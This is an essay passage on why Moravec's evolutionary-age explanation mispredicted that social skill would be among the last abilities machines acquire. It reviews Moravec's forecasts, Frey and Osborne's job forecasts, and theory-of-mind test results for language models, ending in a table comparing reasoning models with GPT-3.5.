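# Why evolutionary age mispredicted the social skill of language models

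## Moravec's paradox and what counts as social skill

Moravec's paradox is the observation that formal reasoning is easy to give to machines while perception and movement are hard, the reverse of how these feel to people. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, explained it by evolution, arguing that the longer natural selection has refined a skill, the harder it is to reproduce in a machine. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) accordingly put social interaction among the last human skills that computers would match, along with locomotion and hand-eye coordination.

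Instead, software that can write a consoling reply to a stranger or explain a faux pas in a short story reached the public years ago, while a robot that can reliably clear the table in an ordinary home still has not.

Whether language models understand the people they answer is still disputed. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) reviews the research and takes neither side. In a large battery of tests, GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored below people only on faux pas stories, apparently because it was too cautious. Some robots now clean homes for money, including those of a San Francisco company covered in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026). One such company, Tau Robotics, charges $30 an hour, but remote technicians watch through VR goggles and take over when a robot gets stuck. Experts expect it to take at least another five or ten years before humanoids do housework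 reliably, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*.

The available numbers fit that estimate. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the Californian robot maker Figure claims that its humanoids completed 56% of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes new to them. *SC3-Eval* (2026), a paper about judging robot control models from generated video, gives figures for table clearing. The best of four versions trained for the job met one success criterion in 96% of real attempts, a second in 72% and a third in 35%. The researchers used these versions to try out an evaluation method, so better robots may exist, but 35% is a low success rate on any criterion that matters.

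### The observation and its explanation

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Two years earlier, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had remarked that people are least aware of what their minds do best. In 1994, the psychologist Steven Pinker concluded that in AI the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard.

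Moravec (1991) recounts in *The Universal Robot* how laboratory researchers were surprised to find reasoning easier to program than seeing and grasping. By 1965, computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their machines. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. The gap remained two decades later. Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played grandmaster chess if someone typed in the moves, but the best robotic machine for finding and moving the pieces was complicated and unreliable.

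Moravec also roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving around in the real world.

Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, points out in Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) that robots today can perform acrobatics that are very difficult for a human, but picking up a Coke can is very hard for them. He adds that people, himself included, are poor judges of which feats in robotics are impressive.

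The 1988 sentence is about perception and mobility. Social skill comes in only through the evolutionary-age argument used to explain it, which claims that older skills are harder to reproduce. Social life is old, so by that argument it ought to be hard for machines. A machine with social skill therefore counts against the explanation but not against the observation. Moravec was right about much else. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) thought that computing might soon automate most of people's informational needs and leave construction, repair and cleaning to people, which is a fair description of 2026. His mistake was to group social interaction with physical skills.

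### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

A large part of dealing with other people is what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and to predict what they will do. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term in a study of chimpanzees. They called it a theory because beliefs and wishes cannot be observed directly and have to be inferred, and because the inferences can be used to predict behaviour.

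Premack and Woodruff's experiment shows how hard it is to test whether an animal attributes mental states to others. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas, and then offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly 21 times out of 24. Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah attributed to the man a desire for the bananas and some knowledge of how to get them. But they granted that this result alone could not rule out a simpler explanation. Sarah had solved similar problems herself, and she might only have been completing a familiar sequence, with no idea of what the man wanted. Much of the argument about language models, which produce text by continuing sequences, is over which of these two explanations fits them.

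The standard test, the false-belief task, came a few years later. It asks how someone will act on a belief that the test-taker knows is false. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) traces it to the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner in 1983. In the best-known version, from *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), a child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes away. While she is gone, Anne hides the marble in her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

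The right answer is the basket. To give it, the child has to combine Sally's desire for the marble with her belief that it is where she left it (Leslie, 2000). The belief has to be false for the test to be very informative. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly by pointing at the marble, without thinking about Sally. Once Anne has moved it, a child who knows only where the marble is will point to the box.

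A child could also fail by not following the story or by forgetting it. To check for this, Baron-Cohen and colleagues also asked where the marble really was and where it had been in the beginning, and every child in the study answered both questions correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 preschoolers without a diagnosis, with an average age of about four and a half, answered correctly on both trials, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Of the 20 autistic children, 16 failed both trials, and all 16 pointed to where the marble really was.

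A sceptic could still object that the difficulty lies in keeping track of any outdated picture of the world, whether or not it is someone's belief. Debbie Zaitchik devised a control for this in 1990, which The Transmitter's article *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes. Sally puts a ball in a basket and takes a Polaroid photograph of it. Anne then moves the ball to a box, and the person being tested must say where the ball will be in the photograph. As in the original test, an old representation no longer matches the facts, but there is no second mind to reason about. Someone who answers correctly about the photograph but not about Sally has trouble with minds in particular. Such controls matter at least as much with machines, because a program can reach the right answer in ways that no child would.

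### Three things that go by the name of social skill

Reasoning about Sally is only one part of getting along with people. Baron-Cohen and colleagues called theory of mind a component of social skill, and their data support this, since four autistic children passed the task even though a diagnosis of autism required social impairment. It therefore helps to separate three abilities that the phrase "social interaction" covers.

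A written scene might describe a colleague who says she is "fine" after a bad meeting, without looking up, and goes on packing her bag. A reader who concludes that she is upset has inferred her state of mind from a description. The Sally and Anne story tests this ability when an experimenter presents it in words, and ordinary conversation depends on it constantly. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), a paper on how language models represent people, links theory of mind to pragmatics, the grasp of what an utterance means in its context and what it implies socially. A guest uses pragmatics when he hears "it's getting late" and reaches for his coat. Theory of mind, pragmatics and the ability to reply suitably make up written social skill, which is understanding and answering people when the situation and the replies are in words.

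An observer in the room has to notice the lowered eyes and the packing himself, among everything else that is going on, and soon enough to respond. Live social perception is reading people from faces, gaze, voice, posture and timing as events happen. The written description spared the reader most of this by picking out the details that matter. The two abilities may be separate in people too, and psychologists at least test them separately. Gross's *Inferring mental states from animated faces in autism* notes that many autistic adults pass the story tests, and describes the use of animated faces as a different approach.

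Influencing people is a separate skill. The colleague's friend may want to cheer her up, talk her out of resigning or get her to blame somebody else for the meeting. The friend succeeds only by changing what she feels, believes or does, and understanding her state of mind is not enough. Theory of mind certainly helps, and for some purposes it may be indispensable. Keller and Eisenmann explain that deliberate deception requires it, because a person who sets out to plant a false belief must understand that others can hold false beliefs. Other kinds of influence need much less. A slogan can sway a million people whose minds its author never considered individually, and a flatterer can do well with a single trick.

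Someone could also be excellent at reading faces but hopeless at changing anyone's mind, or the reverse. So there is no single answer to whether machines can do social interaction, and Moravec's forecast may be wrong for one of the three skills and right for another. A system that only reads and writes text does not do live perception, however well it handles stories and arguments.

### Language models and dangerous capabilities

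Language models, which contradicted the forecast, are programs that produce text by predicting it. A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, adjusts those numbers based on the surrounding text, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

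Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, mostly from the internet. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is whatever comes next. Earlier systems each learned one job, such as translation, from examples that people had labeled. Researchers were surprised that large models trained only to predict text could do a very wide range of jobs.

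Post-training is later training that shapes a model's behaviour. Developers show the model examples of instructions and good responses, so that it answers a request when it might otherwise just continue the text. They also have people rate its answers, then adjust it to produce more of what the raters prefer. Some post-training uses no raters and instead rewards answers that pass a check, such as correct sums. A chatbot user is therefore talking to a predictor of human writing that developers have trained towards replies people like.

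Language models might learn dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm if someone misused them or if the system got out of control. Standard examples are mass persuasion, cyberattack and help with biological weapons. Persuasion is also a social skill, so Moravec's ordering has some practical importance. Anyone who used it in 1998 to decide what to prepare for would have expected dexterous robots no later than persuasive software, and would have prepared the wrong defences.

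Evolutionary age seemed to predict machines' skill with hands and legs well, but it mispredicted their social skill. Two other factors might have been better predictors. One is how much usable record a skill has left in the form in which a machine would exercise it, and the other is whether an easy automatic check can show the machine that an attempt succeeded.

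## Moravec's argument and the late place it gave social skill

Moravec set out the evolutionary-age argument in *Mind Children* in 1988 and went on using it, with updated numbers, for more than a decade. He never broke it into steps, but it comes to something like this:

1. Natural selection has worked longest on the skills that survival has always depended on, chiefly seeing and moving.
2. As a result, large parts of the brain do these things very efficiently, and people do not notice them at work.
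3. A machine can match a skill only when it has about as much computing power as the brain effectively applies to that skill.
4. The computing power that researchers can afford starts out tiny next to the brain's and grows steadily.

Conclusion: machines will match the newest skills first and the oldest last.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about people. In 1991 Moravec wrote that our ancestors have depended on seeing and moving to survive for hundreds of millions of years, whereas the kind of rational thinking chess requires is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He thought the brain is poorly organised for such thinking and people are not very good at it, though nobody could tell until there were computers to compare them with. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes the 1988 version of the argument in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). In that version, Moravec called deliberate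 reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and claimed that it works only because it rests on much older, mostly unconscious knowledge about sensing and moving.

Moravec explained premise 3 by arguing that the brain can apply hardly any of its capacity to long division. On his account, this makes long division much easier for a machine to match than catching a ball, even though a person uses the same brain for both. In December 2000 he imagined a mad computer designer who rewires a brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second. The rewired brain would outperform early computers a millionfold. A real brain strains tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second, so even a feeble computer is faster. By contrast, the brain uses its neurons well for seeing, so a machine has to match most of what they can do.

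Moravec used pi to show how badly people calculate. William Shanks spent several years working out 707 digits by hand and published them in 1873, but a mistake made every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a new computer produced more than a billion digits on a test run. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) compares calculation to little ripples on a deep, turbulent pool. People can make out the ripples only by calming the water through intense concentration, and using a shallow pan is much easier.

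Moravec had also learned from experience how difficult the old skills are. His doctoral work in the 1970s was on the Stanford Cart, a robot about the size of a card table that steered by television camera. Moravec (1984) reports in *Mobile Robots* that the Cart moved one metre at a time, computed for about 15 minutes before each move, and took about five hours to cross a large room.

### How much computing power a brain is worth

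To get dates out of this argument, Moravec had to put a number on the brain. In 1998 he started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina picks out edges and movement. Its output travels down the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibres, each of which carries the signal from one small patch of the image. Moravec counted this as a million detections, repeated about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for one comparable detection. In MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, that gives:

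1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second = 1,000 MIPS

The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so for the whole brain:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

The second step is much shakier than the first. It assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing for its size as the retina does, and Moravec later called it a "risky extrapolation". It also leaves only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he admitted is probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumed very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. His 1988 estimate was a tenth as large.

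Errors of that size don't change the forecast date much, though. Moravec thought computers were doubling in power every year by the late 1990s, and at that rate a tenfold error moves the date by a little over three years. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used specialised chips to examine 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers need about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed roughly 3 million MIPS to match it, about 1/30 of his estimate for a whole brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov, probably the best player ever, could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. If so, Kasparov and Deep Blue were using about the same effective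 power, which would explain why they were so evenly matched.

This is a weak check. Nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess, and 1/5 or 1/200 would have sounded about as plausible. Deep Blue also played differently from him, searching possible moves to an average depth of fourteen half-moves without attempting human-style strategy. The comparison probably rules out little more than an estimate that is wrong by a factor of many thousands.

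Robot vision gave Moravec better evidence for premise 3, because robots had gained a series of visual skills as the hardware improved. A 1 MIPS computer could track a white line, and programs running at 100 MIPS could follow a road. He expected 10,000 MIPS to be enough for finding objects in clutter, which took about an hour at 10 MIPS.

Moravec used the same premise to explain why AI had been disappointing. By his account, computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because research groups moved to cheaper machines as funding tightened. Computer chess was the major visible exception. Computer companies lent chess programs their best hardware for the publicity, and one of these programs had beaten the world champion. Moravec concluded that most of AI had lacked computing power more than ideas.

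Moravec relied on premises 1 and 2 to predict the order in which machines will acquire human skills, which none of these numbers determines. A total for the whole brain gives a date only for the last skill to arrive, whichever that is, and in 1998 he made no separate estimate for social interaction.

### Social interaction on the peaks

Moravec described the order as a slow flood rising over a "landscape of human competence", where the high ground is whatever people do best. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, theorem proving and chess are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the high mountain peaks. The water stands for growing computer power. Moravec wrote in 1998 that it had begun to drown the lowlands about fifty years earlier, when machines replaced human calculators and record clerks, and had now reached the foothills. He expected it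 to cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048.

Moravec gave no specific reason for placing social interaction among the peaks. His general rule was that people are strong in areas long important for survival and weak in areas far removed from it, and dealing with other people presumably belongs in the first group. He also did not rank the three peaks. On its own, his picture implies only that machines will become good at dealing with people at roughly the same late stage as they become good at walking and handling things.

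At the end of the passage containing his forecast, Moravec wrote that once the water covers the highest peaks, there will be machines that can "interact as intelligently as any human on any subject". This describes conversation, so it is hard to defend the forecast by saying that he meant only dealing with people face to face, which is a different skill from answering them in writing. The standard he described is also very high, and a machine could have a great deal of social skill long before meeting it.

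Moravec had been grouping skills this way for twenty years. Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, listed language and common sense reasoning next to seeing and hearing as the things computers do worst. He reasoned that large portions of the nervous system are devoted to these skills, so computers were unlikely to match people at them until they could process as much data as those portions do. The skills all come naturally to people and, if he was right, take up a lot of brain, but they don't share an evolutionary age, since language is far younger than sight.

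### Models of people in the third generation of robots

Moravec was much more specific in his December 2000 essay, where he expected useful robots to arrive in four generations, each with about the brainpower of a more advanced animal than the last. The essay gives no year for the third generation, but Moravec (2003) repeated the scheme with dates in an encyclopaedia article, *robotics*. The table combines the two.

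| Generation | Computing power | Comparable animal | What it can do | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,000 MIPS | Lizard | Almost any simple chore, by rigid programs | Around 2020 |
| Second | 100,000 MIPS | Mouse | Improve at its job through reward and punishment | Within a decade of the first |
| Third | 5 million MIPS | Monkey | Rehearse tasks in a simulated world that includes people's minds | By 2040 |
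| Fourth | 100 million MIPS | Human | Abstract and generalise | Before 2050 |

The first generation of robots would clean, fetch, mow lawns and guard homes without understanding anyone. The second would run "conditioning modules", programs that send a positive signal for results such as finishing a job fast and a negative one for results such as breaking something. Over many repetitions, the robot would come to favour whatever had worked.

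In Moravec's scheme, robots model people only from the third generation. Before acting, such a robot would rehearse the task in a simulation of its surroundings. The simulation would cover physical facts, such as how heavy a thing is, and cultural ones, such as where it belongs and what it is for. It would also cover psychological factors, which Moravec listed as goals, beliefs, feelings and preferences, a list close to a definition of theory of mind. In his example, someone asks a robot why there are candles on the table. The robot consults its simulation of the house, its owner and itself, and explains that it set them out because its owner enjoys dining by candlelight, and that it likes making its owner happy.

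Moravec thought that building these simulators would take thousands of programmers, as well as robots sent out to gather experience. This was a reasonable expectation in 2000, and it helps explain why he thought machines would take so long to understand people. If someone has to program a model of human feelings piece by piece, it will arrive late, however long ago the human skill evolved.

Moravec knew that machines could learn from recorded examples. In 1998 he described Sphinx II, a speech recognition program at Carnegie Mellon whose word detectors came from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers. He expected large factory computers to process training sets and distil the results into programs that could be copied into any number of robots. Apart from the robots, this is roughly how companies now produce language models. But he evidently did not consider that a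 training set could also teach a machine about goals and feelings.

The four generations also fit awkwardly with the flood, because they start with the oldest skills, such as a lizard's ability to get around, and end with human abstraction, while the flood reaches the oldest skills last. Moravec reconciled the two orders by expecting conventional AI to keep improving its reasoning programs while roboticists retraced the evolution of animal minds from the bottom up. Eventually someone would join the two lines of work. Until then the reasoning programs would depend on people to connect their symbols to the world, just as a medical diagnosis program needs a practitioner to type in the symptoms.

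Moravec expected social skill to arrive after the first household robots, but a strict reading of the evolutionary-age argument would put it well before walking. By his own dates, amphibians crawled out of the water 370 million years ago, and our small primate ancestors arose soon after the dinosaurs died out 65 million years ago. If modelling other minds is a monkey's skill, as his table of animals implies, then it is less than a fifth as old as walking. Moravec put it later because he expected engineers to follow evolution's route, which is a separate assumption and arguably the one that contributed most to the misprediction.

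### The dates and the order

Moravec's predicted dates varied. In 1978 he expected truly smart machines by 2010. In 1991 he expected robots that simulate their surroundings between 2020 and 2030, and in a 1995 *Wired* interview, included in Elon University's collection of predictions, he expected the third generation by 2030. By 2003 the date was 2040. When an interviewer asked him in 1997 whether a robot could ever understand a terrorist's psychology better than a human could, he said this was 40 or 50 years away, according to the excerpt in Afflictor's *There Will Come A Time When Robots Will Understand Us Better*.

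His expectations for the middle of the century were steadier. In *Robots* (2000), Moravec predicted that by then no human task, physical or intellectual, would be beyond effective automation, and in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robot brains to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. Some of his short-range forecasts were good. In 2000 he expected small robot vacuum cleaners in homes around 2005, and the Roomba was on the market by 2003, though it bounced around the room without the map he had thought such a robot would need.

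Moravec's deadline for the peaks, about 2048, is more than twenty years away. Nothing so far contradicts it, because a skill that machines acquire early still falls within the half century he allowed. If he had predicted only that machines would do everything people do by then, it would be too soon to call him wrong.

The 2003 timetable got the order wrong. Robots that can do almost any simple chore were due around 2020, and machines that can talk sensibly about what their owners believe and feel by 2040. The chore robots are late, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Whatever one thinks goes on inside such a program, it could explain why someone might put candles on a table for a person who likes candlelit dinners.

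Moravec expected household robots to arrive before machines that could discuss feelings. Only the reverse order fits what happened, at least for the part of social skill that people can exercise in writing. Shifting his whole timetable would not fix the error. If everything arrived twenty years later than he thought, that would explain the lack of household robots, but nobody should have a machine that discusses feelings until about 2060. If everything arrived twenty years earlier, chatbots would be no surprise, but homes should have had robot servants since about 2000.

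### Forecasters who agreed for other reasons

Other people also expected social skill to resist automation, but did not base this on evolution. The best known are Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford, who estimated in a 2013 working paper that 47% of jobs were exposed to advances in machine learning and robotics. They thought that, without major technological leaps, creative work would stay safe, as would two kinds of work on Moravec's peaks: work requiring social intelligence and manual work in unstructured surroundings.

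A decade later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne explained that jobs requiring human-level social intelligence had seemed safe because chatbots were bad at conversation, even in plain text. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT had launched ELIZA, a program that turned whatever users typed into a question, so that someone who mentioned a friend's betrayal would be asked why they felt betrayed. Nearly half a century later the state of the art was Eugene Goostman, a bot that convinced nearly a third of the judges in a contest that it was a person. It posed as a boy from Odessa with poor English and no knowledge of English culture, which excused its bad answers.

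They did not consider all work with people safe, however. In 2013 they placed telemarketers among the workers most at risk. Selling over the phone is a social activity, but much of it is routine, and they considered social work safe only if it needed human-level social intelligence.

Mitchell made a similar judgement in 2021, a little over a year before ChatGPT. She listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, along with making sense of a scene and walking down a crowded sidewalk without bumping into anyone. Her main example, taken from the psychologist Gary Marcus, was charades. People find it much easier than the board game Go, but it requires acting, language and theory of mind, which she considered "far beyond anything AI can accomplish today".

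Mitchell quoted Moravec's explanation with approval, so her forecast is not fully independent of his. The lesson she drew from it, though, was close to Minsky's, that people underestimate what they do without effort because they don't notice how much goes into it. That may well be true, but it doesn't help predict which of these skills machines will acquire first. Mitchell listed translation between hundreds of languages among the things that had turned out relatively easy for machines, and conversation among the hard ones. Both are uses of language, and there is no obvious evolutionary reason why a machine should manage one years before the other.

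Her example has held up in part. Charades requires miming in front of other people, which a text-only program can't do, however well it guesses what a described gesture means. Language and theory of mind have turned out to be weaker examples of what machines can't do, although psychologists and computer scientists still argue about how much theory of mind machines really have.

In 2013, Frey and Osborne described what would prove them wrong. They noted that a computer could, in principle, make a subtle joke if it had a large database of human jokes and a way to score its own attempts. In their reappraisal they wrote, "We now have both." The database is the text used in pretraining, and the scoring comes from the people who rate answers in post-training. Frey and Osborne had identified the right ingredients ten years early, and both concern how a machine could learn the skill rather than how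 long people have had it. But they based their forecast on the chatbots of the time.

An example from Frey and Osborne shows how uneven the results were in 2023. A user asked ChatGPT for a *Seinfeld* scene in which Jerry has to learn bubble sort, a simple method for sorting a list. George says that even a monkey could learn it, and Jerry makes a passable joke by answering that he's not a monkey, he's a comedian. In the same script, Elaine orders a chicken salad and the audience laughs for no reason that Frey and Osborne could find.

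Frey and Osborne's new rule of thumb was that if people can do a task remotely, machines can potentially take it over. Walmart was already using AI to negotiate prices with some of its vendors. Amazon kept human account managers for brands such as Nestlé and used AI for smaller contracts that might not otherwise have been worth the time. Frey and Osborne expected call centre operators and travel agents to disappear, but longstanding relationships to stay with people because these depend on trust and meeting in person. They also thought companies would not want to risk those relationships on a program that makes things up.

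The new forecast has the same weakness as the old one, since it starts from what current systems can't do. It also suggested that language models were probably already close to their upper limit, but they have improved a great deal since then. The 2013 forecast, however, explicitly assumed that there would be no major leaps, and one later occurred. Moravec's forecast had no such condition. He expected computing power to keep growing enormously and social skill to come late anyway.

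In 2023, Frey and Osborne still thought that Moravec's paradox held for robots, and here too their explanation did not depend on evolution. Besides the amount of training data, they pointed to the harm mistakes can do. Somebody can delete a reference that a chatbot invents for an essay, but a driverless car that hallucinates in traffic may kill someone, so companies will tolerate far more errors from the chatbot.

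## How language models do on written tests of social understanding

Psychologists already had written tests of social understanding, so researchers could give the test stories to a language model and mark its answers. The first scores were low. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a 2022 study in which Maarten Sap and colleagues found that language models did badly on question-and-answer tests of social common sense. A year later, Sean Trott and colleagues found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, struggled to match people's answers to false-belief tasks.

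In early 2023, by contrast, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 got 93% of false-belief tasks right, about the level of a nine-year-old, as *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) notes. According to Keller and Eisenmann, a research assistant who did not know his hypothesis wrote forty new stories for the study, so that a model could not simply repeat answers from its training text. Some followed the pattern of Sally and Anne, and others featured a container with a misleading label. In the version that a journal published in 2024, GPT-4 solved only 75% of the tasks, like a six-year-old. The later version presumably set a stricter test, because GPT-4 does better than GPT-3.5 on nearly every comparable test.

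Kosinski trusted the tests, and he argued from his results that anyone who does should accept that the models have theory of mind. Those who don't accept this, he argued, should ask what the tests have been measuring in children.

### Sam and the bag of popcorn

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied soon afterwards by altering Kosinski's stories. In one of the originals, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see into it, and she reads the label. Kosinski gave GPT-3.5 this story followed by the start of a sentence, and measured the probability the model gave to each possible ending. The model gave 100% to "popcorn" as what Sam would see if she opened the bag, and 99% to "chocolate" as what she believed was in it before then. It gave 82% to "chocolate" as what she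 loved eating, in a sentence explaining why she was delighted to find the bag. On this original version, the model seemed to distinguish what was in the bag from what Sam believed was in it.

In Ullman's version the bag is transparent. Sam reads the label, but she can also see the popcorn, so the label should not fool her. GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that she believed the bag was full of chocolate. But when the sentence was about what she loved eating, it gave popcorn 58% and chocolate 36%. The two answers are inconsistent, since Sam would have to be delighted by popcorn in a bag she believes is full of chocolate. Ullman had at first reported chocolate for both questions. He later found that a stray second space before one of the sentences had by itself changed the model's answer.

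He tried other changes too. GPT-3.5 expected Sam to believe the label if she could not read (98%), if a friend whom she believed had told her to ignore it (97%), and even if she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%). In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too. GPT-3.5 correctly expected John to think that the cat was in the basket, but it also expected Mark to think so (99%), although Mark had moved the cat. This failure is the hardest to excuse, because the story is almost the same as before and does not require knowing about plastic or labels.

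Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a program gets a hundred small multiplications right, such as 5 × 5, but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the small products and has no general method. Its score of 99% doesn't mean that it has almost learned to multiply.

The analogy works only if someone who has the skill would pass the altered test, and Ullman assumed they would. Strachan and colleagues later tested changes of this kind on 757 people, who also failed on half of them. Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, point out that the models still did significantly worse than people. So the changes are harder than they look, but this does not fully explain the models' errors.

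### Seeing a thing and knowing what it is

A wrong answer about the transparent bag could mean that the model loses track of what Sam believes, or that it tracks beliefs correctly but does not connect transparent plastic with seeing the popcorn. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty, Bergen and Jones (2024) tried to separate these explanations by adding one piece of information to the story at a time.

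The study ran each version of its 14 stories 20 times. In a typical story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam, so random guessing would score 50%. The table shows how often the models chose the real contents.

| What the story adds to "transparent" | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
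| Nothing | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" in place of "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Explaining that anyone could see inside the transparent container made no difference. This counts against Keller and Eisenmann's suggestion that models fail because they have never seen a transparent bag, since a model that lacked only this experience should have done better with the explanation. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped somewhat, but GPT-4 came close to its usual score on the original task only when the story said she recognised the contents. The versions about the label and about visualising show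 that the extra length and the mention of her mind explain only part of that improvement.

The models therefore missed the step from looking at something to knowing what it is. Pi and colleagues consider this step arguably crucial to theory of mind, which seems right, since people judge what others know largely by what those others have had a chance to see. GPT-4 had trouble working out how a belief arises, but could use one well enough once the story supplied it. That is a modest achievement here, because if we are told that Anna recognises the ice cream, we more or less know what she believes. Pi and colleagues concluded that the models were doing more than matching patterns but had a less robust theory of mind than people, and the evidence for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fits that description well.

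### Irony, hints and a remark about curtains

Understanding false beliefs is a small part of written social skill, so a fair comparison needs other tests as well, given to both models and people. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 five kinds of test in 15 separate sessions each, and compared them with 250 people. They added new items to the published ones, in case the published ones were in the models' training text.

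The human sample and all three models did almost perfectly on false-belief tests. GPT-4 beat the human sample at recognising irony, at working out what a hint was asking for, and on the "strange stories", in which a character says something untrue, for example as a joke or a white lie. GPT-3.5 matched the human sample on hints and strange stories but did worse on irony, and Llama 2 did worse than the human sample on all three.

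The remaining test was about faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes that Jill will get some new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and people usually see that she did not. GPT-4 correctly identified that Jill would be hurt, but typically answered that the story did not make clear what Lisa knew, which is strictly true but misses the point. When asked whether Lisa more likely knew or did not know, GPT-4 gave the right answer every time. Its low score came from not committing to an answer, which Strachan and colleagues suspect was a result of training it not to make things up.

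Llama 2, otherwise the weakest of the three models, got nearly everything right on the faux pas test and outscored people. But the right answer to the key question was always that the speaker did not know. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker knew, that the speaker did not know, or neither. GPT-4's answers shifted between versions much as those of 900 people did. Llama 2 was no more likely to answer that the speaker knew when the story implied it than when the story left it open, and it found an offensive remark in every story, including those without one. It had apparently scored well by defaulting to the answer that the speaker did not know. The original scores alone would have put Llama 2 first and GPT-4 well below people, even though GPT-4's answers were the ones that depended on what the stories implied.

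### Reasoning models and the old failures

Those models date from 2023. Developers have since built reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models learn much of this habit in post-training that rewards answers that pass an automatic check. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested four reasoning models: OpenAI's GPT-5 (released in 2025), Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini. They also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off.

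The standard tests are now too easy for language models. All four models tested passed the Sally and Anne stories, and only Grok-3-mini erred on the second-order version, which asks what one character thinks another believes. Claude with reasoning made no mistakes on the most complicated stories, which involve up to five layers of one person thinking about what another thinks. GPT-5 made one partial mistake in the full set of established tests. In 2023, most language models still scored below children aged seven to ten on tests from the same set.

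De Haan and colleagues tested whether Ullman's changes still caused errors. They wrote a new story for each kind of change because the originals had been online for years and might have been in the training text. The table compares their results with GPT-3.5's. The last column averages the four reasoning models' scores on the two questions about each story, with half marks for partly correct answers.

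| Change to the story | GPT-3.5 in 2023: probability of the wrong belief | Reasoning models: average score on a new story |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent container with a false label | 95% | 94% |
| Character cannot read | 98% | 81% |
| Trusted friend has explained | 97% | 94% |
| Character wrote the false label | 87% | 88% |
| Object moves between transparent containers | 94% | 13% |
| Object is on the container, not in it | 97% | 0% |
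| Character hears about the move in advance | 97% | 100% |

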